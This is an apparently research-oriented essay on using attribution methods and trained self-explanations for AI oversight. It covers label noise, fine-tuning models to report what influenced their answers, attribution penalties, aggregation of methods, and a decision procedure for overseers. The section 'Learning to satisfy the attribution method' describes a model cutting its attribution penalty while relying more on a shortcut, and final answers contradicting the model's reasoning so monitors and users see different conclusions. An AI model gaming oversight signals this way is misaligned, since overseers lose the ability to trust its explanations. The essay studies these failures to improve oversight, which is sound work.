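An overseer who grades self-explanations compares them with labels, and errors in the labels lower the score of even a perfect self-explainer. Suppose a model rates how much each passage in a prompt influenced its answer, and the overseer correlates these ratings with attribution scores. Each attribution score is X = T + E, where T is the passage's true influence and E is error. Each rating is Y = U + F, where U is the rating the model would give on average and F is the variation around it. The labels' reliability is Var(T)/Var(X), and the ratings' reliability is Var(U)/Var(Y). If the errors are unrelated to each other and to T and U, they increase both variances but leave the covariance of X and Y unchanged. It follows that

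observed correlation = Cov(T, U) / √[Var(X) Var(Y)] = true correlation × √(label reliability × report reliability)

With a label reliability of 0.45, a perfect self-explainer scores √0.45, or about 0.67. A mediocre one with a true correlation of 0.6 scores 0.40, so the gap between them shrinks by a third. Averaging four such labels would raise the reliability to 0.77 and the maximum score to 0.88.

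Using a reference model also caps the correlation, and averaging can't raise this cap. Chlenski and colleagues found that one model's attributions typically explained 45% of the variation in another's. A model that reported its own leave-one-out scores perfectly would therefore correlate at only 0.67 with the reference model's scores, even if the overseer measured those exactly.

Li and colleagues trained models to describe what activates a network's internal features, but their labels were noisy. Their best-known labels were existing descriptions of those features. A trained model's descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to these labels, but they predicted the features' activity about as well as the labels did, with a correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.43. At least part of the 24-point shortfall therefore reflects faults in the labels.

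Yes-or-no labels are least reliable for borderline cases. Zhou and colleagues label a suggestion "influential" or "non-influential" by asking the model the question four more times without it. Suppose the model adopted the suggestion and would give the same answer without it with probability p. If p is 0.1, the label is "influential" 95% of the time and "non-influential" 0.4% of the time. If p is 0.5, each label comes up 31% of the time and the rest go unscored. Self-explanations in this study were wrong more often when the model's knowledge was uncertain, and noisy labels may be part of the reason. Annotators questioned only 8 labels in a sample of 100 mistakes, but someone reading a case may not realise that another four tries could have produced a different label.

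### When labels and reports share a bias

The formula does not hold if the labels and the reports contain the same error. Suppose 45% of the variance in the labels is true influence, 30% is a bias towards eye-catching words, and 25% is random error. A report that contains only the true influence correlates with the labels at 0.67. A report with the same bias as the labels correlates with them at √0.75, or 0.87, although its correlation with the true influence is only 0.77.

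Because the bias recurs in every run of the attribution method, the overseer would measure a reliability of 0.75 and a cap of 0.87. After correction for that cap, the biased report would score 1.00 and the truthful report 0.77. The bias matters even more in training, because a model trained on biased labels can acquire it.

### Three ways to train self-explanations

| Approach | Label | Training | Baselines |
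|---|---|---|---|
| Matching attributions (2025) | Rank correlation between the attribution for the answer and the attribution for the explanation | Prefer the best-matching of five explanations to the worst | Untrained model; fine-tuning on the best explanations alone |
| Predicting interventions (2025) | What the model outputs after the removal of a hint or the replacement of an internal activation | Fine-tune a copy of the model to state the result | Untrained copy; a different model with the same training |
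| Counterfactual labels (2026) | Whether the answer survives without a given piece of information | Fine-tune on the model's own responses with a corrected last line | Untrained model; stricter instruction; acknowledgment in the reasoning; shuffled labels |

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, start from the idea that a model's explanation should draw on the same words in the question as its answer. They had two small Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and explain each answer five times. They computed attributions with LIME or a version of Integrated Gradients, then trained the models with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text of a pair.

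The gains were small. On commonsense questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21 with LIME and from 0.43 to 0.44 with Integrated Gradients. Fine-tuning on only the best explanations lowered the LIME correlation to 0.11. Admoni and colleagues also report that training nearly doubled the score of the worst explanations on easy science questions, but that score went from −0.02 to 0.02. Picking the best of five explanations from the untrained model gave a LIME correlation of 0.31, well above the average after training, though some of that advantage comes from picking explanations that scored high by chance because of errors in the LIME scores.

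The benefit partly depended on letting the trained model answer the questions too. For the smaller model, the LIME correlation rose from 0.225 to 0.247 when the trained model both answered and explained, but only to 0.227 when it explained the original model's answers. The larger model kept most of its gain in the second test, which is the relevant one for an overseer who wants to explain a model already in use.

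The training improved the correlation by roughly 10% to 14% on other sets of questions, but it did not carry over to other attribution methods. Models trained with Integrated Gradients did no better than before when Admoni and colleagues scored them with LIME. The two methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time and shared about 60% of their top three. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five explanations would also agree on the best one 20% of the time and share 60% of their top three on average. One method's preferences therefore seem almost useless for predicting the other's.

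Even a perfect match would not show that the explanation is true. The explanation's attribution shows which words in the question influenced it, but an explanation can draw on the right word and still make a false claim about that word.

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by training a model to predict the result of a specific intervention. In their ablation task, a multiple-choice question ends with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the model must predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. In their patching task, they run "Paris is the capital of" through a network but replace an internal activation with the matching one from "Rome is the capital of". The model must predict whether this changes the output, and to what.

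| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's results | Hint removed | Activation replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83% | 64% |
| Trained Llama 3.1-8B | 58% | 54% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 9% | 5% |

The percentages are the share of predictions that were right in every detail. Li and colleagues interpret the copy's lead over Llama as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. A simpler explanation for the hint task is that the copy can answer the question itself to find out what Qwen would say without the hint. Llama's knowledge differs from Qwen's, so its own answer is a worse guide to Qwen's. The predictions are useful to an overseer under either explanation.

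Li and colleagues kept the original Qwen model fixed and changed only the copy, so the trained copy describes the original rather than itself. This suits an overseer who can keep using the original and consult the copy. They also trained separate models for the two tasks, so the results don't show that learning to predict ablations helps with patching.

### Teaching a model to report what its answer depended on

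Zhou and colleagues first tested whether eleven frontier models acknowledged the influence of a user's suggestion. They used balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on suggestions that changed its answer and on those that didn't, so guessing scores 0.50. No model scored above 0.66. Nine credited the suggestion in at most 31% of the cases where it had changed the answer. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference.

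The team then trained four open models on the models' own responses. They kept the reasoning and answer and rewrote only the last line, which names the information the answer relied on or states that there was none. Balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and the other three models reached 0.85 to 0.90. With shuffled labels, Qwen3-8B scored 0.50, so the improvement came from the labels and not from practice at writing the line. A stricter instruction without training gave 0.51.

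Another baseline trained the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning. The model's reasoning then scored 0.74, but its final answer, which is all the user sees, stayed at 0.50.

A simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it would do about as well as the 0.86. It would score 0.76 to 0.89, because models rarely arrive at a wrong suggestion by themselves. The harder test covers only answers that agree with the suggestion, so this rule scores 0.50. On that test, the three models with results scored 0.69 to 0.82 after training, up from 0.49 to 0.68. They had learned something about when an answer depends on the suggestion, but they still made many mistakes.

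Training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI, and its benefits transferred unevenly to other settings. On metadata attached to the question, which training had not covered, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75, but the gain shrank to 0.04 when the team reworded the template. On longer passages from an existing benchmark, it rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. For notes in the system prompt, it barely changed. When a prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.75, but the trained Qwen models identified another AI's answer as influential in only 8–9% of the cases where it was.

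Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting other influences. Its balanced accuracy on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to credit either a suggestion or nothing. Training on these labels therefore requires examples of every kind of information the model will receive.

The three studies use different scores, so the sizes of their gains aren't comparable. But labels from interventions have a clear advantage because an overseer can check a disputed label by running the intervention again. If LIME and Integrated Gradients rank explanations differently, the overseer has no such way to settle which ranking is right.

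### Penalising unwanted attributions

Attributions can also enter the training loss directly, to discourage a model from relying on certain parts of the input. Ross and colleagues proposed an early version in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), which penalises gradients outside the area a person has marked as relevant. The general form is

L = L_task + λ Σ mᵢ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the attribution score of part i, mᵢ is 1 for unwanted parts and 0 for the rest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to the model's weights, θ. If the score is the plain gradient, that derivative is

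∂(sᵢ²)/∂θ = 2 × (∂f/∂xᵢ) × (∂²f/∂θ∂xᵢ)

Wherever the output is locally flat, ∂f/∂xᵢ is zero and the penalty has no effect on the weights, even if the model relies on part i.

This can leave a shortcut untouched. Suppose an image classifier's confidence is f = ax₁ + x₂ − ax₁x₂, where x₁ is the background, x₂ is the object, and a is the confidence from the background alone. At the start a = 1, both cues are present, and we want training to reduce a. The table shows how strongly each penalty pushes a down.

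| Attribution method | Score for the background | Pull on a |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With either of the first two methods, a stays at 1 and the loss shows no problem, but the model will still recognise the background when the object is missing. Integrated Gradients detects the shortcut, but it gives black pixels a score of zero when the baseline is black, so its penalty can't discourage reliance on a dark background.

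Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, replace the gradient with a search. They divide each image into 50 regions and pick up to ten, one at a time, that best support the prediction. The score for a set of regions S is

F(S) = p(label | only S) + 1 − p(label | everything except S)

This combines sufficiency with the effect of removal. If v₁ is the region picked first and Sᵣ contains the first r regions, the loss is

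L = L_task + λ₁ F({v₁}) + λ₂ Σ max[0, F(Sᵣ) − F(Sᵣ₋₁)]

The λ₁ term applies only if v₁ lies outside the marked object, and the sum includes only later picks that lie outside it. Both λs are 0.5. To limit computation, the team applied the penalties every tenth training step, and only to images the model already classified correctly with high confidence.

The search makes discrete choices, which have no derivative, so Chen and colleagues treat the chosen order as fixed and pass the gradient only through the model's predictions on the masked images. The λ₁ term trains the model to be less confident when it sees only the unwanted region and more confident when that region is missing. In the two-cue example, if the search picks the background first, the term pulls *a* down with a strength of 1.

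If the search picks the object first, the pull on a is zero. The team also treats F(Sᵣ₋₁) as a constant, so the λ₂ term lowers F for the whole set Sᵣ, which can include the object. In the example, F for both cues together is 2 for any a, so the penalty is positive but can't reduce the shortcut. In a real network, it could even weaken the model's confidence in the evidence it should use, and the task loss would have to counteract this.

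Training a model on masked images with ordinary labels has a similar effect, so the fairest comparison is with models that get the same object masks but no attribution loss. On one dataset, the attribution loss raised a ResNet image classifier's accuracy from 41% to 56%, but randomly removing backgrounds during training also gave 56%. Across two datasets and three kinds of model, accuracy averaged 68.6% with the attribution loss, 67.6% with random background removal, and 67.4% with objects pasted onto other backgrounds. The attribution loss beat both alternatives in three of the six comparisons. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the masks, while the attributions add a modest and inconsistent amount.

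Chen and colleagues also applied the loss to a model that operates Android apps. The share of successful clicks rose from 84.6% to 89.2%, compared with 87.7% for training with a reward for correct clicks. These percentages fit a test set of 65 tasks, which would make the improvement three clicks. The team presents this as a preliminary result from single training runs.

### Rewarding individual tokens

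The token rewards of Wu and colleagues follow this formula, in which Iᵢ is a token's estimated influence:

rewardᵢ = R + ηwᵢR, where wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / Σ|Iⱼ|

R is the reward for the step, and η is 0.5. The average gain over rewarding only the final answer ranged from 2.5 to 9.4 points across five text settings, each tested on seven mathematics benchmarks.

Another experiment separates the effect of the attributions from that of the reward model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% with answer rewards, 50.6% when the team added the same step reward to every token in a step, and 53.8% when the rewards also varied with attribution. The attributions therefore account for 3.2 points of the 5.8-point gain.

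Other work reports gains that are harder to credit to attribution. In *Pinpointing Crucial Steps*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) score each reasoning step by how much it raises the likelihood that the model being trained assigns to the answer. Their system averaged 51.4% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for a standard method. But it also included a two-stage curriculum, extra examples built from partial solutions, and measures to keep the model exploring, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the step scores. The scoring method also has a weakness, since a step that merely states the answer would score highly.

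*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used attributions to decide which tokens deserved credit on questions about images. This raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 64.0% to 65.3%, though scores on two of them fell slightly.

### Better task scores and correct attributions

The experiments by Wu and colleagues give a good reason not to read these gains as evidence that the attributions are right. Their formula uses the size of a token's influence and ignores its sign. For example, if a correct step has a reward of 1 and its three tokens have influences of 0.3, −0.3 and 0, the tokens get rewards of 1.25, 1.25 and 1. The second token gets the same bonus as the first even though it lowered the step's score.

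Wu and colleagues also tried a version that respects the sign, which would give 1.25, 0.75 and 1. It averaged 52.6%, about a point worse. So the better model was trained either with a formula that discards correct signs or on attributions whose signs are wrong, and we can't tell which from task performance.

The scores appear to carry some useful information, because the results depend on which null token stands in for a missing word. With the padding token, the average was 53.8%, but with the end-of-response marker it was 50.3%, slightly below the result without attributions. If any uneven rewards would work, the choice of null token should matter less. However, none of the six ablations in the paper's table shuffles the weights among the tokens of a step, which would be the most direct check. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, shuffling the labels removed the entire gain.

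An attribution can also be useful without being correct about its target. A method that always favoured numbers and operators might concentrate learning on the tokens where mathematical mistakes happen, even if it misjudged their influence on the reward model. Perfect attributions would still distribute bad rewards if the reward model were poor. Swapping in a different reward model lowered the average from 53.8% to as low as 50.0%.

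One could check the token scores by replacing each token in a few hundred of the steps, rerunning the reward model, and comparing the actual changes in reward with the estimates. This is too slow for training but feasible for a sample. A close match would show that the approximation works, regardless of the mathematics scores.

### Learning to satisfy the attribution method

Once an attribution is part of the training target, a model can lower the penalty without dropping the behavior that the penalty was supposed to remove. Take a model whose confidence depends only on the background, x, through the S-shaped curve

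f = 1 / [1 + exp(−k(x − 0.5))]

With k = 4, the gradient at x = 1 is 0.42, and removing the background lowers the confidence by 0.76. With k = 20, the gradient is only 0.0009, but removing the background lowers the confidence by nearly 1. A gradient penalty would push k up from 4, because a steeper curve is flatter at its ends. The attribution would then approach zero while the model relied even more on the background.

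It is less clear whether trained models do this. The strongest sign that they do is that training did not transfer between LIME and Integrated Gradients. Admoni and colleagues deny that their models exploited quirks of one method, because cosine similarity also improved even though they had trained only on rank correlation. But both measures use the same attribution scores, so a quirk in those scores could raise both. Still, the lack of transfer does not prove exploitation, because LIME and Integrated Gradients measure different things.

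Training on a report can also change the report without changing the reasoning behind it. After the training by Zhou and colleagues, the last line contradicted a draft in the model's reasoning in 26% of the responses that contained a draft, up from 2%. Many of these contradictions may be corrections, since the last line became much more accurate. But in these responses the model did not simply copy its earlier conclusion, so a monitor that reads the reasoning and a user who reads the answer could see different conclusions.

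The image results are more encouraging. Chen and colleagues checked how often the top-scored area fell on the marked object, using attribution methods that were not used in training. The rate rose in five of six comparisons. For the ResNet, it rose from 38% to 49% under Grad-CAM, a method based on gradients in a late layer. The 2017 gradient penalty did almost as well in the same test, at 48%. So training against one method can change what other methods show, at least when people have marked the right area in advance.

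This still doesn't prove that the classifiers stopped using the background, because, as Chen and colleagues warn, overlap with the object doesn't establish what caused the prediction. The direct test is to replace the background with something unlike the masks used in training and see whether the prediction changes. An overseer who trains against an attribution method should reserve at least one such intervention for evaluation, because the method's own scores are no longer independent evidence once the model has been trained on them.

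### Models built for valid attribution

All of the work so far attaches attributions to models whose original training did nothing to make them valid. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the conditions for valid attribution into the model from the start. They require an attribution to predict the effect of an intervention to within a set tolerance ξ:

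|observed change in output − predicted change| ≤ ξ

They also require the intervention to produce inputs of a kind the model saw in training, which most ablations fail to do.

Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to write by filling in masked words, so a masked word is a normal input. To score a word, one masks it and records the change in the output. The model also passes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts, such as sports or a formal tone. The logit of each possible next word is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder:

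logit = Σ (contribution of each concept) + remainder

Deleting a concept's contribution from this sum changes the logit by exactly the amount attributed to the concept, so ξ is zero for that intervention. To teach the model these concepts, Madsen and colleagues built a library of over 33,000 concepts and trained a system that labeled more than a trillion tokens with them.

The loss in capability was moderate. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The concept layer makes up 4% of its parameters. In smaller training runs spanning a thousandfold range of computing power, the penalty for adding the layer stayed roughly constant as models grew, and the concepts scored better on measures of how well they worked.

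These guarantees are narrower than the phrase "inherently interpretable" suggests. A concept labeled "sports" could also contain hidden information about gender, which would make the label incomplete even if the concept's contribution were calculated exactly. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also describe their method of tracing outputs to training data as measuring similarity rather than causation.

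Training with masks doesn't cover every kind of removal either. In the standard form, which the paper describes, each token is masked independently with the same probability, so a prompt with one long passage masked and everything else intact would almost never occur. An overseer would use this kind of removal to test the effect of a document or a user's hint. Training on masked passages as well would be a natural fix.

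Substitutes also remain a problem. If two passages both contain the answer, each would score zero, and anyone who added the scores would wrongly predict that masking both has no effect.

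## Combining attributions and deciding whether to rely on them

When two attributions still conflict after their settings have been matched, an overseer can combine them, report a range, or decline to use either.

### Averaging the scores

The simplest combination puts the scores on a common scale and averages them. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, proved how much this can help. Take a method's error to be the squared gap between the change in output that its scores predict and the change that actually occurs. Then

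error of the average = average error of the methods − average squared distance between each method's prediction and the averaged prediction

Suppose removing a passage lowers the output by 0.4. If one method predicts 0.2 and another 0.6, their average is right. If both predict 0.6, averaging changes nothing. If they predict 0.4 and 0.6, the average of 0.5 is worse than the first method's prediction. Averaging is therefore at least as good as picking a method at random, but it can be worse than using the best one.

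Decker and colleagues also measured how stable attributions were under small changes to an image. The plain average was more stable than every individual method on only one of five networks. On three of the other four, the most stable method was Guided Backpropagation. Its attributions barely changed in an earlier test when researchers randomized a network's weights, so stability is a poor reason to prefer an attribution.

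An older variant divides each feature's average score by the standard deviation across methods, to give less weight to features on which the methods disagree. This can rank trivial features too highly. Suppose two methods score one word 0.5 and 0.3, and another word 0.1 and 0.1. The averages are 0.4 and 0.1, but dividing each by its standard deviation plus a constant of 0.01 gives 3.6 and 10, so the second word now ranks higher.

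### Keeping only what the methods agree on

A stricter approach drops or penalises disputed features. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) averages three methods' rankings and subtracts a penalty when the methods disagree about a feature's sign. If a feature's raw scores are v, v and −2v, averaging them gives zero and the feature disappears, but this scheme keeps it at a reduced rank.

Dropping disputed features can remove the ones that matter. In the earlier three-feature function, leave-one-out ablation ranks x₃ first, while Shapley values rank x₁ and x₂ first. If we keep only features that both methods rank first, none are left, even though x₁ and x₂ together supply most of the output.

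### Weighting the methods

*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga et al., 2023) gives more weight to methods that agree with the others. It converts each method's scores to ranks, then weights each method by its average alignment with the others. Alignment can be measured by top-k overlap or by comparing neighbours, which means checking whether the five cases with attributions most similar to a given case's under one method are also similar to it under another.

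Pirie and colleagues call these weights "confidence", but the weights don't depend on whether a method has been right before. Suppose three methods share a bias and have an alignment of 0.9 with each other but 0.3 with an unbiased fourth. The three each get a weight of 0.7 and the fourth gets 0.3, so the fourth's share of the total weight falls from 25% under plain averaging to 12.5%.

To test AGREE, the team used its combined scores as feature weights in a predictor that relies on the most similar past cases. With scores for individual predictions, AGREE matched or beat plain rank averaging on seven of eight datasets. With scores for whole datasets, it did no better than rank averaging. The first result shows that the scores picked out informative features in the data, but the explained model may not have used those features.

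Decker and colleagues weight methods by accuracy. For each prediction, they alter the input many times, record the changes in output, and choose the weights whose combined attribution best predicts those changes. Quadrupling the number of alterations halves their bound on how far the weights fall short of the best possible ones. Accuracy is a sounder basis for weighting than agreement, but measuring it requires the interventions that attributions are supposed to make unnecessary. An overseer with a question about one passage could remove that passage and observe how the output changes. Weighting also cannot correct an error that all the methods share.

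### Reporting a range over good models

Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, report how much a variable's importance varies among good models. They resample the data many times and, for each new dataset, find every model of a given type whose loss is within a set margin of the best. They then pool the results:

RID(k) = average over datasets of the share of good models in which the variable's importance is at most k

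The resampling matters because the set of good models is unstable. Across resamples of one 124-row dataset, its size ranged from ten models to over ten thousand. In one resample, a variable's importance was between −0.1 and 0.33, a range that includes zero, while in another it was between 0.33 and 0.36.

In simulations where the true importance was known, the method's ranges contained it 95% of the time. Each alternative missed it almost every time for at least one variable. In data on HIV-infected cells, a little-studied gene called LINC00486 had an importance above zero in 78.4% of the pooled distribution. This figure is roughly how often a good decision tree relied on the gene, not the probability that the gene affects HIV.

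Such ranges suit claims about data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) found that when equally accurate models agreed more, their explanations tended to match the data-generating process more closely. But *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), on detecting poultry disease from sound, warns that a constant background artifact can also produce high agreement across models and methods. For example, if every recording from sick birds contains the same hum, every model can learn it.

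The method is of little use for overseeing a language model because it requires finding all the good models, which Donnelly and colleagues could do only for decision trees, linear models and models closely related to linear ones. The range also wouldn't describe the deployed model.

### Abstaining

An overseer can also decline to use an attribution. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) train a "rejector", a second model that rates the quality of each explanation. If the rating falls below a threshold, the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation and can pass the case to a person. They train the rejector on attribution scores, estimates of the attributions' faithfulness and stability, and a label that marks each explanation as good or bad.

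On five datasets, the rejector ranked a good explanation above a bad one with a probability between 0.67 and 0.99. However, the good and bad labels came from rules that depended largely on the rejector's own inputs. An explanation was labeled bad if it was in the bottom 10% for faithfulness or stability, or if its scores contradicted a list of features that ought to matter. The rejector may have reached the highest figures mainly by relearning these rules.

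The model's confidence was a poor substitute for a rejector. On sleep data, ranking explanations by the model's confidence scored 0.24 (chance is 0.5), so more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations.

Stradiotti and colleagues also asked people who knew football to rate explanations of a model that predicts whether a shot will score. After the team removed explanations on which the raters disagreed, the rejector achieved 0.64, compared with 0.53 for the best alternative. These ratings measure whether an explanation looks sensible, so a rejector trained on them might have withheld the attribution that exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting". For oversight, it would be better to train the rejector on the results of interventions and still show the reviewer any attribution it rejects.

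### When a second flag helps

Agreement can also be used to filter answers, sending one to a reviewer only if two methods flag it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers depend on a hint, and each method flags 70% of those and 20% of the rest. Each method then produces 70 correct flags and 180 false ones, so 28% of its flags are correct.

If the methods' errors are independent, both methods flag 49 of the dependent answers (70% of 70% of 100) and 36 of the others (20% of 20% of 900), so 58% of the answers that both flag are dependent. Both methods flag 85 answers and neither flags 585, so they agree on 670 of the 1,000. Chance agreement is 62.5%, so kappa is (0.67 − 0.625)/0.375 = 0.12.

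| Who flags the answer | Kappa | Flags | Correct flags | Dependent answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method | – | 250 | 28% | 30 |
| Both, independent errors | 0.12 | 85 | 58% | 51 |
| Both, identical on half the answers and independent on the rest | 0.56 | 168 | 36% | 40 |
| Both, always identical | 1 | 250 | 28% | 30 |

If the accuracy of two attribution methods is held fixed, the second becomes less useful the more often it agrees with the first. Their agreement adds evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent.

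Kappa can also be high because both methods are accurate. If each method flagged 95% of the dependent answers and 2% of the rest, with independent errors, kappa would be 0.78 and almost every answer flagged by both would be dependent. We therefore can't tell from kappa alone whether two methods are both good or are mediocre and make the same errors.

An overseer can test whether two attribution methods make independent errors by removing the hint from a sample of prompts, collecting 200 answers that don't change, and counting how many of them both methods flag as relying on the hint. At a false-alarm rate of 20% each, both methods would flag about 8 of these answers if their errors were independent and about 40 if their errors were identical.

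### Training a model so that methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead of combining its attributions. Their method, PEAR, adds a reward for agreement between two attribution methods to the training loss:

L = (1 − λ) L_task − λ [μs + (1 − μ)p]

Here s is the rank correlation between the two attributions, p is the ordinary correlation between their scores, λ sets the weight on agreement, and μ divides that weight between the two correlations. The published formula has a plus sign before the second λ, which would penalise agreement, but the accompanying text describes rewarding it.

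The team trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets, rewarding agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the loss, it rose from 56%, close to the 50% expected from random orderings, to 79%. The reward lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on the electricity-price dataset, and the networks stayed more accurate than linear models on all three datasets.

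Schwarzschild and colleagues added columns of random numbers to the data to check whether the methods now agreed on nonsense. With the electricity data, LIME put a random column in its top five for 11.8% of inputs after normal training and 9.1% after PEAR. These results are reassuring about useless features, but they don't show whether the attributions are right about the features the model uses.

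In the three-feature function f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + 0.3x₃, the gradient ranks x₃ first and Integrated Gradients ranks it last. Training could make them agree in at least two ways:

- It could remove the −x₁x₂ term. Both methods would then give (1, 1, 0.3), and removing either answer passage would lower the output by 1, as the scores indicate.
- It could raise the weight on x₃ from 0.3 to 0.6. The gradient would give (0, 0, 0.6) and Integrated Gradients (0.5, 0.5, 0.6). Both correlations would be 1, and both methods would rank x₃ first. But removing the two answer passages together would lower the output by 1, compared with 0.6 for removing x₃.

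The reward for agreement is the same in both cases, but only the first change makes the model easier to explain. Agreement after PEAR shows that the choice of method matters less for the new model, but it isn't evidence that the attributions are correct or evidence about the original model. Agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients is especially uninformative because the model was trained directly to produce it.

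PEAR made the networks closer to linear, which could be a real simplification. But penalising large weights made other networks similarly linear and hardly improved agreement between attribution methods, possibly because the methods can disagree even on a linear model.

### Verbal labels and fixed cut-offs

People often interpret kappa using a scale Landis and Koch published in 1977. In the version Hughes gives, agreement is "slight" up to 0.2, "fair" up to 0.4, "moderate" up to 0.6, "substantial" up to 0.8 and "near-perfect" above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, and Hughes advises that the right threshold may depend on the context. On this scale, agreement in the hint example is "slight" for the useful pair of methods and "near-perfect" for the redundant pair.

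Thackshanaramana B proposes scoring the reliability of each input's explanation by the average rank correlation between the attributions of several models that make the same prediction. An explanation scoring above 0.7 can be reported with confidence, one between 0.5 and 0.7 is tentative, and one below 0.5 should not be treated as definitive. These thresholds come from a test that calculated the score from four models and compared them with a fifth. The fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time when the score was above 0.7 and 34.1% when it was below 0.5.

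Thackshanaramana B describes the score as a heuristic without formal guarantees, calibrated to the study's own data. It predicts whether another accurate model would give a similar explanation, so a low score doesn't mean the deployed model's attribution is wrong. The worked example also appears to contain an error. It gives a correlation of 0.30 between two models' attributions for a defendant, but the listed weights imply about 0.66, which falls in the "tentative" range, not the lowest one.

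Baker (2026), in *Psychometric Tests*, starts from the mistakes that low reliability causes. Baker studies questionnaires and exams, and assumes that true scores and errors follow normal distributions. If a test has reliability R, the probability that it puts a person on the correct side of the average is

½ + arcsin(√R)/π

This is 75% at a reliability of 0.5, 82% at 0.7 and 90% at 0.9. Baker concludes that classification often needs a reliability above 0.7.

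Picking out extreme cases is harder, and Baker recommends a reliability of at least 0.9 for it. By Baker's formula, a test with a reliability of 0.7 finds about 54% of the people who are truly in the top 5%, and a test with 0.9 finds about 74%. Finding 80% requires a reliability of about 0.94. Picking the most influential 5% of passages is a similar task, although attribution scores often include a few very large values, which would make the top passages easier to find.

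### Setting the limit from the cost of errors

None of these cut-offs takes account of what a mistake costs. In the hint example, let b be the value of catching a dependent answer and c the cost of reading a flagged one. If the methods' errors are independent and the reviewer always recognises a dependent answer, the options are worth:

- both methods must flag: 49b − 85c
- one method: 70b − 250c
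- either method may flag: 91b − 415c
- read everything: 100b − 1,000c

| Value of a catch, as a multiple of the reading cost | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 1.7 | Read nothing |
| 1.7 to 7.9 | Read answers that both methods flag |
| 7.9 to 65 | Read answers that either method flags |
| Above 65 | Read everything |

Kappa is 0.12 throughout, yet the best option ranges from ignoring the flags to reading every answer. Requiring the methods to agree is a mistake when missed cases do a lot of harm.

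The same reasoning applies to a formal finding against a model. If a false finding does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, a finding is worth making only if it is more than 90% likely to be true. When three independent methods all flag an answer, they would be right 83% of the time. Requiring four to agree would raise that to 94%, but would catch only 24 of the 100 dependent answers. Removing the hint from the suspect prompts is far more practical than finding four independent methods.

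### A decision procedure

1. Name the claim. Write down the version of the model, the output, the change to the input, and the cost of each kind of error. "This answer would change without the hint" is specific enough, but "the model paid attention to the hint" is not. Stop if no intervention could count against the claim, because then no attribution can be validated for it.

2. Measure estimator noise. Run the method five times on perhaps 50 inputs with the model fixed, and count how often the resulting decision changes. Small movements in the scores don't matter if the same answers are flagged each time. If decisions change too often for the costs in step 1, use more samples. Stop using the method if that doesn't help.

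3. Compare methods that answer the same question. Match the choices that Sarpong and Commey list, such as the baseline and the meaning of an absent feature, and discard methods that address a different claim. If the rest agree, keep the cheapest and go on to step 4. If they disagree, test them all. If no method addresses the claim, skip attributions and rely on interventions.

4. Test by intervention on held-out cases, meaning cases that played no part in choosing the method, its settings or the cut-off. Stop if the error rate exceeds what the costs in step 1 allow.

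5. Decide separately for each use, as described below. An attribution that is good enough for flagging may fail as audit evidence or as a training target.

The intervention test needs a scoring rule chosen in advance. Shanklin and colleagues note that most faithfulness tests average an error or a score over cases, while others correlate predicted with observed changes. A method that doubles every effect would have a perfect correlation but a large average error, so correlation is the wrong rule when a fixed threshold will turn the attribution scores into labels.

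The test should also compare attributions with a trivial baseline. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that, with their linear probe, SHAP scores for individual sentences correlated at 0.41 with the size of features' effects, while scores averaged over many sentences correlated at −0.27. When they considered only features active in the sentence, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.29, so the individual scores no longer did better. Much of their apparent success came from knowing which features were active, which requires no attribution.

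The number of test cases needed depends on the error rate the overseer can accept. To show with 95% confidence that a method is wrong less than 5% of the time, it must be right on 59 random cases in a row, or on 92 out of 93. Ten successes in a row would be compatible with an error rate of 25%.

### Flags, audit evidence and training targets

Flags only have to justify the time spent reading the flagged answers, but the overseer should also read a random sample of unflagged answers to estimate how many faulty ones the method misses. In the example with one method, about 4% of unflagged answers depend on the hint. If flagged answers are faulty no more often than unflagged ones, the overseer should stop using the flags.

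When an overseer uses attributions to gather audit evidence, they should only suggest which cases to investigate. The overseer then runs the intervention on every case it cites as evidence and drops any finding the intervention doesn't confirm. Estimating how common a problem is requires a random sample, because flagged cases aren't representative. In the example, 28% of the answers flagged by one method depend on the hint, compared with 10% of all answers.

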